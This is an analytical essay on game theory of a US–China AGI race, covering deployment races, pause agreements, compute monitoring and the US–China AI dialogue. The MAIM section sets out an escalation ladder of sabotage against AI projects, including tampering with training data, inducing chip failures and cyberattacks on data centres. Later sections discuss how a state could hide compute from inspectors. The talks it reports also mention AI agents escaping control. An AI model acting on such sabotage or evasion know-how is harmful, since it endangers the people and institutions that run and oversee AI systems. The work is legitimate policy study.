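The racing models concern how fast a state develops AI. Once a state has a powerful system it does not fully trust, it must decide whether to deploy it now or keep working on its safety and risk letting a rival deploy first. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concluded that two rivals in this position would both rush, however great the danger. That seems to contradict the RAND study's finding that a large enough shared loss makes restraint stable. Two older ideas from economics, the fear of being beaten and the value of waiting, help explain the disagreement.

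### The fear of being beaten

In a preemption game, each player chooses when to act, and waiting risks letting the rival move first. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models two firms that each decide when to adopt a new technology.

Suppose the first firm to adopt earns 2 if it moves in year 0, 14 in year 1, 22 in year 2, 27 in year 3, 30 in year 4 and less after that. The second firm earns 22 no matter when the first one moves. A firm that didn't fear being beaten would adopt in year 4. But its rival could then adopt in year 3 and earn 27 instead of 22. Each firm keeps gaining by moving a little earlier than the other, back to year 2, when going first earns no more than going second. The first firm ends up with 22 instead of the 30 it could have earned without the fear of being beaten.

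Fudenberg and Tirole also found an exception. Suppose both firms could wait until year 8 and adopt together, earning 31 each. Neither would adopt earlier, because going first would earn it at most 30. If adopting together earned them only 28 each, one of them would adopt in year 4 or earlier. Rivals can therefore both wait if each would earn less by going first than by waiting together.

### The value of waiting

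Dixit and Pindyck (1994) explain in *Investment under Uncertainty* why a firm should often delay a profitable investment that it can't undo. Suppose a factory costs 100 to build and is worth 120 today. Next year it is equally likely to be worth 180 or 60. Building today earns 20. A firm that waits builds only in the good case, so it earns 80 half the time, or 40 on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth 36 today, so waiting is better.

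If the value could still rise or fall by half, the firm should build today only if the factory is already worth about 169. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found in simulations that it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost. The earlier models of entry showed that a factory the firm cannot resell may deter a rival, but when the future is uncertain, being unable to resell it is also a reason to wait.

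Option games combine the two ideas. If a rival would take the whole project as soon as the firm hesitated, waiting would be worth nothing, and the firm should build once the factory was worth slightly more than 100. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) showed that rivalry can also delay investment. In its model, two firms decide when to start research that may lead to the same patent. Starting early gives a firm a head start but also prompts its rival to start sooner. For some values, both firms hold back for fear of setting off a patent race, and they begin later than a firm with no rival would.

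The firms hold back because the rival can still respond and win. In Tan's model it cannot, because the first deployment ends the game.

### Why the cost of ruin cancels

Tan, who revised the paper in May 2026, models two states that could each deploy AGI. He uses five quantities:

- V is the value of a working AGI.
- I is the cost of deploying it.
- π is the chance that it works safely.
- D is the loss each state suffers if it does not.
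- S is the share of the prize that goes to the state that comes second.

The state that deploys first expects (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I. The other state expects SπV − (1 − π)D. Both payoffs contain the same expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, because a disaster would hit both states whoever caused it. The loss drops out when a state compares going first with going second, and going first is better when

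V > I/((1 − 2S)π)

With I = 1, π = 0.5 and S = 0, a state prefers to go first once the prize is above 2. The gamble itself breaks even only when the first state's payoff reaches zero, which happens at

V = (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π)

If D is 100, the prize has to be worth 102.

| Prize | Payoff from deploying first | Payoff from coming second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −50.5 | −50 |
| 2 | −50 | −50 |
| 40 | −31 | −50 |
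| 102 | 0 | −50 |
| 200 | 49 | −50 |

Tan calls the range of prizes between 2 and 102 the "suicide region", because a state deploys there even though it expects to lose by doing so. If D rises to 1,000, the break-even prize rises to 1,002, but states still prefer going first once the prize is above 2. Tan therefore concludes that a greater danger widens the region without delaying deployment. (His formula for the region's width subtracts the larger threshold from the smaller one, but the conclusion is right.) A planner who counted both states' losses would wait until the prize reached 202.

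The cancellation is exact only if both states are equally likely to deploy safely. Suppose one state thinks its own system has a 50% chance of working and its rival's has 49%. Going first then also lowers the expected loss from ruin by 1, which covers the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy even for a worthless prize. A larger D makes it more eager. Tan sees this reasoning in AI company leaders who say they must compete because their rivals would be less careful. By the same formula, a state that thought its rival's system was safer would hold back, and a larger D would make it more reluctant.

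Tan places his paper within the theory of real options, and the prize in his model fluctuates randomly. But his thresholds compare payoffs at a single moment, so they leave out what a state might gain by waiting to learn more. He leaves the question of when best to deploy to later research.

### The contrast with nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence works differently, according to Tan. A state that refrains from a first strike expects to survive, because its rival fears retaliation and refrains too. Waiting is worth about 0, so the loss from a failed strike counts only against striking. With the same numbers, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is above 102, and a larger D raises that threshold. If the chance of destroying the rival's weapons were 5% instead of 50%, the threshold would be 1,920. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan argues that more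 chips and bigger models will therefore not bring the stability that nuclear weapons did.

The nuclear calculation assumes that the rival will not strike. A state sure that its rival was about to launch might do better by striking first. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a payoff of −5 for a state that is hit without striking and −4 for each state if both strike at once. If neither strikes, both get 0. Nuclear peace is then one outcome of a coordination game, and it lasts because each side expects the other to hold back. Much of the contrast with AGI comes from Tan's assumption that the rival will deploy.

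### What happens if nobody deploys

Tan gives no payoff for both states waiting, although Fudenberg and Tirole's exception depends on it. Suppose each state gets 0 if both wait, the prize is 40 and D is 100. If both states deploy at the same time, each has an even chance of being first. The table lists the American payoff first.

| | China waits | China deploys |
|---|---|---|
| US waits | 0, 0 | −50, −31 |
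| US deploys | −31, −50 | −40.5, −40.5 |

If China deploys, the United States faces the danger whatever it does, so D does not affect the choice and deploying is better. If China waits, the United States can avoid the danger by waiting too, so D counts fully against deploying. This is a coordination game, and Tan's result covers only the case in which China deploys.

In the RAND study by Abraham and colleagues, the shared loss also has no effect on a state's choice when its rival is already speeding up. But the study includes the case in which both states hold back and avoid that loss. The two studies therefore reach the same conclusion about what a state should do if its rival is sure to move, but differ on whether to assume that it will.

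The game changes at Tan's two thresholds. When the prize is below 2, waiting is best whatever the rival does. Between 2 and 102, the states face a coordination game. Between 102 and 202, they face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by deploying even if the rival waits, although both would do better if neither deployed. Above 202, each state prefers both deploying to both waiting. Mutual restraint can therefore last throughout the suicide region.

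The size of D now matters in two ways. It raises the upper threshold, and it lowers how confident a state must be that its rival will wait before waiting becomes its own best choice:

| Prize | Confidence needed if D = 100 | Confidence needed if D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 40 | 23% | 2% |
| 90 | 79% | 5% |

In reply to the RAND study, Tan argues that it describes a choice made before a race begins, whereas in his model the race is under way and the rival accelerates by default. But a rival that has raced to build a system still has to decide whether to release it, and it faces the same payoff table. Tan also cites the recent acceleration in the United States and China as consistent with his model. This is weak evidence about payoffs because, as Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, AI developers are plainly going fast, but it is not clear that going fast is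 good even for them.

### Why waiting may still collapse

A stronger argument for Tan's conclusion is that waiting may have to end. He assumes that the chance of success grows with the time spent on safety research. Suppose the chance of failure halves every five years, so a system has a 50% chance of working after five years and 75% after ten. With a prize of 40 and D of 100, deploying alone is worth −31 in year 5 and 4 in year 10. Waiting together until year 10 therefore turns a large expected loss into a small expected gain.

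But if each state expects the other to deploy in year 10, it would rather deploy the day before, because coming second would be worth −25. The rival expects this and moves earlier still. As in the example of the two firms, the date keeps getting earlier until going first is no better than going second. For a prize of 40, that happens when the system has only a 2.5% chance of working. In this example, restraint is easier to sustain if the states expect safety research never to succeed, because then neither would ever want to deploy alone.

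*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no single final move. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety improves at a fixed, slower rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, and it would end both firms' profits. The firms can keep level with safety forever and earn more as safety improves. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced and by 12% if they kept level with safety. Both firms then do better if they both keep level with safety, provided racing carries a constant risk of disaster above 8% a year.

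The two economists found that only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, while both racing and pacing are equilibria when it is intermediate. When the risk is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but unconditional racing is not. A firm with a lead can reduce the danger on its own by pausing until its rival catches up. If the danger is great enough, it will want to pause, so a plan to race whatever happens is not credible. This weakens Tan's assumption that the rival moves regardless.

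Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, as in Fudenberg and Koh's other model of racing firms. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Developers now release better models every few months, which resembles Fudenberg and Koh's gradual race more than Tan's single deployment. Tan's model would fit better if AI research sped up so much that one release settled the contest.

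### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work and proposes changing the payoffs instead. One proposal is to penalize only the state or company that deploys an unsafe system. The penalty appears in just one of the two payoffs, so it doesn't cancel. With the same numbers, a penalty of 20 raises the threshold for rushing from a prize of 2 to a prize of 22. A penalty of 200, twice D, raises it to 202, the threshold a planner would choose.

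Nobody could collect the penalty after a catastrophe, so the developer would have to post the money in advance. It would lose this deposit if it deployed without a safety certificate from an independent body, whether or not anything went wrong. In Tan's formula, however, the developer pays the penalty only when the system fails. If the developer were certain to lose the deposit for deploying without a certificate, a deposit of 100 would be enough in this example.

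Tan accepts that nobody could put up a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks liability would work best against disasters that people survive. A regulator can hold a company's deposit, but there is no authority above the American and Chinese governments to hold theirs, so a third country would have to, as in the proposal to keep American chips abroad.

He also proposes sharing the prize, for example through a windfall clause, an advance promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits from AI. The table shows how sharing changes the size of the prize at which states start to rush.

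| Share going to the state that comes second | Prize at which states rush |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 40% | 10 |
| 45% | 20 |
| 49.5% | About 200 |

Sharing has little effect until the split is almost even, because deploying has so little downside that even a small advantage from going first is worth having. Near-equal sharing would also stop the unravelling in the ten-year example, since neither state would gain by going first. But Tan expects AGI to give the winner overwhelming power, so nobody could then force it to keep its promise to share.

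Monitoring would help while a rival was clearly far from deploying, because the leader could then wait safely. Tan warns that it could backfire once deployment was near, since a laggard that saw its rival about to deploy might release an unfinished system first. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize-sharing.

### How much second place is worth

Tan assumes that the state that comes second gets almost nothing. The record so far does not support this, as Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones. Boris Babic and Brian Wong argue in Fortune (2026) that AI competition is closer to a stag hunt than a race, partly because one country's use of AI does not use it up for others. But in Tan's formula, states would still prefer to go first once the prize was above 20, even if the second state gained 90% as much as the first without taking anything from it.

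Coming second could also be much worse than getting nothing. Suppose that losing to a working foreign AGI gave a state a payoff of -60, perhaps because it lost its independence. With a prize of 40 and D of 100, a state would then need to be 44% confident that its rival would wait before waiting itself, instead of 23%. This would still be a coordination game, because the loser's payoff doesn't matter to a state whose rival is waiting. The LessWrong essay makes the same point, and in its calculation a 10% chance of disaster is enough to make mutual restraint an equilibrium if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good.

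If the second state to deploy did better than the first, no state would rush to deploy. Abraham and colleagues mention this possibility, since a laggard might benefit from the leader's work. It could also learn from the leader's mistakes, if those mistakes were survivable.

### Whether a warning disaster would slow the race

Some AI safety researchers expect that a limited disaster, an AI equivalent of Chernobyl, would push governments to cooperate, but Tan disagrees. A disaster would raise estimates of D, but D cancels, so states would keep racing unless they also introduced liability or prize-sharing. If each state believed its own systems were safer than its rival's, the disaster would even make them race faster.

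This prediction assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. If waiting is possible and the prize is 40, a disaster that raised both states' estimates of D from 100 to 1,000 would cut the confidence needed for restraint from 23% to 2%. A public disaster would also show each government that the other had seen the same danger, which private expert warnings cannot do as well.

A disaster could change the other payoffs too. Abraham and colleagues note that minor accidents might cause a public backlash that stalls development and shrinks the advantage of going first. Tan's evidence is that the race accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of catastrophe. But governments can dismiss a warning more easily than an accident that has already killed people, so the acceleration is weak evidence of how they would react to such an accident. A disaster would probably help most if the two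 governments already had some way to check each other's response. Otherwise, each might use the pause to catch up.

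## Sabotage threats and agreements to pause

In Tan's model, a state can only deploy its own system or wait for its rival to deploy. A real government could also try to sabotage the rival's project, or agree with the rival that both will stop. Both options require it to know what is happening inside foreign data centres.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, argue that the threat of sabotage already restrains the leading AI powers. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack and survive the retaliation.

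Suppose a state tries to build superintelligence before anyone else. If it loses control of the system, every country is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate them all. Its rivals have a reason to stop the project in both cases, so a government that expects them to succeed gains little by starting. Hendrycks and colleagues think this needs no treaty, only a shared understanding of the situation. They arrange the possible attacks on a ladder:

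1. Spying on AI developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power plant.
4. Physical attacks on data centres or power plants.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They expect physical attacks to be unnecessary, and compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

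A threat of sabotage is more believable than a threat of war because the attacker loses less by carrying it out. In the earlier example, a rival that would lose 100 from abuse used force if it thought abuse was more than 30% likely. Suppose covert sabotage works half the time and the rival loses only 5 by attempting it, compared with 30 by using force. Sabotage is then worthwhile if the chance of abuse is above 5/(0.5 × 100), or 10%. Worryingly, a government following this rule would sabotage projects that it thought were almost 90% likely to be harmless.

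### What the threat requires

A state will hold back only if it expects its project to fail. Suppose the project costs 40 and would be worth 100 once complete. The state goes ahead unless it thinks the chance of successful sabotage is above 60%. That chance depends on whether the rival notices the project, whether it decides to strike and whether the strike works. If each is 80% likely, the overall chance is 51% and the state goes ahead. If each is 90% likely, the chance is 73% and the state holds back. If the completed project were worth 400, each would have to be about 97% likely for the state to hold back.

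Hendrycks and colleagues have proposals for all three. Governments could learn a lot by spying, since a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would let them watch most AI companies. They could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would help them tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves customers. The model for these inspections is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly unarmed aircraft over their territory to look for hidden military preparations.

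Each side also has to make clear what it would attack and how, so that a cyberattack on a training run doesn't look like the start of a war. This is harder than it was with nuclear weapons, because a launch is a distinct event and AI progress is gradual. Hendrycks and colleagues count defining the thresholds for an attack among the open-ended problems that have no purely technical solution.

The ability to strike depends on the attacker's hacking skills and on the target staying vulnerable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to attack first. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reach a similar understanding not to fortify their data centres. They also want to keep large stocks of chips away from rogue regimes, which might not respond to threats as a cautious government would.

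### Whether the threat would hold

Sabotage could lead to war. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a clear escalation ladder would prevent misunderstandings, that building data centres far from cities would limit casualties, and that many cyberattacks leave few traces. Training runs are unpredictable, so engineers may not realise that someone has interfered.

Hidden sabotage does little to deter anyone. A government that blames its own engineers for a failed training run has no reason to give up, and will probably try again. A government might also blame a rival for an ordinary failure and retaliate. Open sabotage would make the threat clear, but it would also put the victim under pressure to respond. Covert attacks therefore work better for delaying a project, as Stuxnet did, than for persuading a government not to start one.

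States have also tolerated rivals' weapons programmes more often than the theory suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and it had not attacked the Soviet programme either, although both rivals were about to gain weapons that could threaten its survival. Sabotaging software is easier than bombing a reactor, so leaders might be less reluctant to sabotage AI projects.

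A state might also hide its project. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, would be hard to cool or expand, and could push the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction, and insiders could still expose it. This argument works well for one enormous site, but less well for a project spread among ordinary data centres that also serve customers. They suggest that AI inspectors could handle that case by examining code on site and reporting only whether the facility was following the rules, though they call this idea speculative.

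### Sabotage without provocation

The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) casts doubt on MAIM's prediction that rivals will leave a state's projects alone if it restrains itself. The paper models the United States and China as players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. In the simplest version, they choose once, and the equilibrium is for both to sabotage, even though cooperation yields the highest economic growth.

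An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Each country gets a payoff of 5 if neither interferes with the other. Sabotage lowers the victim's payoff by 4 and raises the attacker's by 2.

| Sabotage | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| US cooperates | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| US sabotages | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

Each country gains 2 by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. This undermines deterrence, which works only if restraint protects a state from attack. If Beijing would sabotage American projects anyway, Washington gains no safety by slowing down.

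Root then adds, in turn, the possibility that AGI produces decisive new weapons, repeated rounds, and pre-emptive strikes. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Repeated rounds can sustain cooperation in trade, but an AGI breakthrough might leave no chance to punish a state that cheated.

The last version includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI to others, and leaves some room for cooperation. Suppose that each act of sabotage also spreads dangerous technology, perhaps because stolen models leak, and that this lowers each country's payoff by 1 a year. If the danger lasts one year, the attacker still gains 1 from sabotage. If it lasts three years, the attacker loses 1, and restraint becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. As in the earlier RAND study of racing, cooperation requires a large enough shared danger,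 and both governments have to believe in it.

### Preparing to ride out a breakthrough

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, another RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new weapons that rivals develop with AI, rather than try to win the race or slow it. The idea comes from the nuclear standoff, which became more stable once each side could absorb a first strike and still retaliate.

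In the earlier example, if preparation reduced the rival's loss under abuse from 100 to 40, the rival's threshold for using force would rise from 30% to 75%. A government that could tolerate a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack or race.

The strategy makes sense only if preparation could limit the damage. If AGI gave its owner complete control over other countries, preparation would not help, so doubts about whether winning would be decisive count in the strategy's favour. The strategy conflicts with MAIM in one respect, because a more resilient AI industry is also harder to sabotage. A rival that relied on being able to stop American projects might see new protection for data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance.

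### How long a paused leader stays ahead

An agreement to pause can rest on the milder threat that if one side cheats, the other will restart its own programme. The threat works only if the other side finds out in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by the Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, examines how much time it would have. The paper tests proposals such as Plan A from the AI Futures Project, under which the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race. They would pause in 2035, when AI matched top human experts, and restart in 2040.

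In the model, a follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months

where G is the gap, a is how much the follower gains each month from its own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

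Suppose the gap is 100 units, a is 3.4 and δ is 0.132. The follower first gains about 17 units a month, a pace that would close the gap in six months. But it gains only 10 a month when the gap is 50 and less than 5 when the gap is 10, so catching up takes 12 months. Gan's full model also lets research speed up as AI improves. In that model, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress.

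Gan's 81% follows from a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, which are assumptions taken from the AI Futures Project. The lag is close to current estimates for Chinese models, but nobody has measured how long China would need to catch up with a halted American leader.

### The monitoring condition

The game that Gan builds on this model gives each country 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time, the cheat gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without monitoring this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race. An agreement changes the game in four steps:

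1. Both countries pay for a level of monitoring.
2. Each decides whether to pause or to advance in secret.
3. If monitors discover a breach within the response window, the other country restarts and both get 1.
4. If they discover nothing in time, the cheat gets its 3.2.

The threat to restart is credible because restarting is worth 1 and continuing to wait is worth only 0.6. Let P be the chance that monitors discover a breach in time. Pausing is at least as good as cheating when

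2.5 ≥ 1 × P + 3.2 × (1 − P)

This requires P to be at least 32%, which is surprisingly low. A country that cheats risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7, so a one-in-three chance of discovery is enough to deter it.

The monitoring needed depends on the response window, which is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. If monitors produce an average of m findings a month and the window is w months, the chance of discovery within the window is 1 − exp(−mw). This reaches 32% when mw is 0.383, so a 12-month window requires m to be 0.032, or about one finding every 31 months. Gan sets each country's monitoring cost at 27 times m, or 0.86 here. Before this cost, the agreement is worth 1.5 more than a race, so both countries would sign.

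### Why the window shrinks

During the pause, neither country develops more capable AI, but both keep installing chips to serve customers and do safety research. In the model, compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A follower that starts cheating late in the pause therefore closes the same gap faster than one that starts early. Monitoring has to improve as the pause goes on to catch cheating in time, which makes it more expensive.

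| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Cost of monitoring | Payoff from the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1, so the agreement stops being worthwhile when monitoring costs more than 1.5. That happens in month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.9 months. The visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed by then, which is why Gan calls it a poor measure of how much time a government has to respond.

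Other assumptions move the date a long way, as the next table shows.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
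| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Gan estimates that matched safety research would cut the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. In the game, this raises the payoff from cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. If monitoring costs half as much, the length of the pause sets the limit of 31.8 months. Beyond that limit, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up.

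In the last row, a follower with equal compute that is still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, because it would rely on its own research, which doesn't slow down as the gap closes. An agreement could then begin only if monitoring were cheaper. China's shortage of chips may therefore make a pause easier to police, although export controls that Beijing sees as an attempt to hold it down also make it less willing to sign one. Better security at AI companies would also help by slowing diffusion. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

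### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan describes all these figures as illustrative. The values each country places on survival and on control of AI are not based on evidence, and the cost of monitoring is also invented. The dates help show what makes an agreement last longer, but they are not forecasts of how long one would last.

Greater danger from AI gives both countries a stronger reason to pause but can also make the pause impossible to enforce. In the game, a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, but the risk is 80% in the scenario behind the rest of the model. If the game used 80%, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. The threat would become credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation could hold from then until month 10.4. If the risk were only 28%, cooperation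 would be worth so little that the agreement would fail almost at once.

In the model, being overtaken during the pause also counts as a strategic defeat. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that waited the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still reach the most advanced AI first, in month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead would matter only if the follower could use it immediately, for instance in a cyberattack.

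Governments may want a higher chance of discovery than the 32% the game requires, since a country that did cheat would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause and cost 5.2, more than the 1.5 the whole agreement is worth. That cost covers only resources, not the secrets that inspectors might learn. Even with adequate monitoring, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, so two governments that expect each other to cheat will both cheat.

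The window shrinks only because compute keeps growing, so an agreement that also froze the number of AI chips would largely keep it from shrinking. This freeze would make the agreement much more expensive, because companies would have to give up chips they wanted for ordinary customers.

### What inspectors could check today

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory divide verification into watching declared sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They consider only what is technically feasible.

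They think governments could already monitor declared sites. Inspectors would have access to the chips, tamper-proof cameras would record activity, and instruments would measure power use and network traffic. If doubts remained, the operator could cut the power. Tracking new chips also looks feasible, because production depends on a few companies such as TSMC and ASML.

Finding hidden chips is the weak point. Satellites reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch has located facilities holding only 15% of the total, although it looked only for the largest ones. The 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers may have brought into China would fit into 66 sites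 of 10,000 chips each. Training one model across so many sites would be difficult, but a government with a strong enough reason might try.

If an agreement tracked every new chip, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start. Tracking would also slow the clock in Gan's model, where a country that cheats can use all the compute it has added during the pause. If inspectors watched every declared site, the country could use only its hidden chips, and their number would not grow.

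If a pause let companies keep serving customers, inspectors would need to know what chips were doing as well as how many there were. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 possible tools for this and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. Cloud companies' billing records are available now. Software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work.

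Meters built into the chips would be more reliable, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the companies started in 2027, enough chips with meters would be in use between 2032 and 2035, after the agreement envisaged in Plan A and just in time for its pause. Until then, it would be much easier for inspectors to confirm that a declared site was switched off than to prove that a running site was obeying the rules.

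### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are far from negotiating a verified pause, but they have begun to talk about AI. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led it. After Xi visited Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). UDN reported that the two sides had set the next round for 27 November. American officials described the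 November meeting as the first, so accounts differ on when the dialogue began.

The main result before that meeting was an agreement to set up a channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. Bessent also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He suggested that later talks could cover both AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

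A warning channel could reduce the risk that a government mistakes an accident for sabotage, since the other side could quickly deny involvement. It would do much less to police a pause, because a government that was cheating would be unlikely to report itself. The channel would therefore not raise the chance of discovery in Gan's model. As of mid-November, the governments had not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

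Trump and Xi also met in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military action by itself. No written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Compliance would be even harder to check than with a pause, because an inspector can count chips but can't easily see whether a person approved a strike, so both leaders can signal restraint while giving up little.

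Institutions are another obstacle. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that no single American agency is clearly in charge of testing models, deciding on their release or negotiating with Beijing about the risks, and that China has a similar problem. Trump's own position is also unclear. He told Fox News that he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

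Holding the dialogue within the trade talks may help it survive, because the officials who run it also manage the truce and have reasons to keep meeting. But this also exposes the dialogue to trade disputes. If the truce collapsed in January, the two governments might lose their only regular forum on AI risks when they trusted each other least.

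## What the models leave out about real economies

In most of the games so far, Washington and Beijing are each a single player, and both know all the payoffs. Real governments have departments that disagree, and companies and legislatures put pressure on them. Knowledge also moves between countries in ways a payoff table doesn't show. Some of these omissions can reverse the models' results, while others hardly affect them.

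### Firms and agencies inside the state

In the earlier example, Washington refused to sell chips to China because it valued the trade at 2 and the lost lead at −3. Suppose the 2 is all profit for the chipmaker, and officials count this profit at 1.6 times its value because the company lobbies them well. The sale is then worth 3.2 − 3 = 0.2, so they approve it, although nothing about China has changed.

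Nvidia increased its lobbying spending from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, and went from four lobbyists to 34, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, at times phoned the commerce secretary and the head of BIS, the export control agency, several times a day. A former Commerce official told CBS News that colleagues believed the department had come to put Nvidia's success ahead of national security. The spending figures come from federal filings, but the account of the department's thinking comes from unnamed people. Nvidia said it works with the industry to comply with the rules.

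Chip companies don't always get the rules they want. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would write limits on the best chips into law and give Congress more oversight of export licences. In September 2026 Nvidia and AMD were asking the administration to get such provisions removed, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. Two months later, shortly after the Republicans lost the midterm elections, the Commerce Department tightened its own rules. Companies can still press for changes, because the department's export control bureau, BIS, is accepting comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

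Departments also disagree with each other. In November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies doing so. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said he understood both sides, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

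These divisions matter most for the models of retaliation, in which a state punishes a breach because the other state chose it. Zhou Mi, a Chinese commerce ministry researcher, told Bloomberg that Beijing recognises that American agencies have "different practices", according to The Straits Times. If Beijing would gain 4 by retaliating against a rule that will last, but lose 6 by retaliating against one the president is about to soften, it should wait until it is more than 60% sure the rule will last. An outside observer might mistake the delay for great patience or for weakness.

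### Bargaining at home and abroad

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international negotiation as a two-level game in which leaders bargain with foreign governments and, at the same time, with the groups at home whose support they need. He thought "the state" should take a plural verb, because top officials disagree on nearly every important issue.

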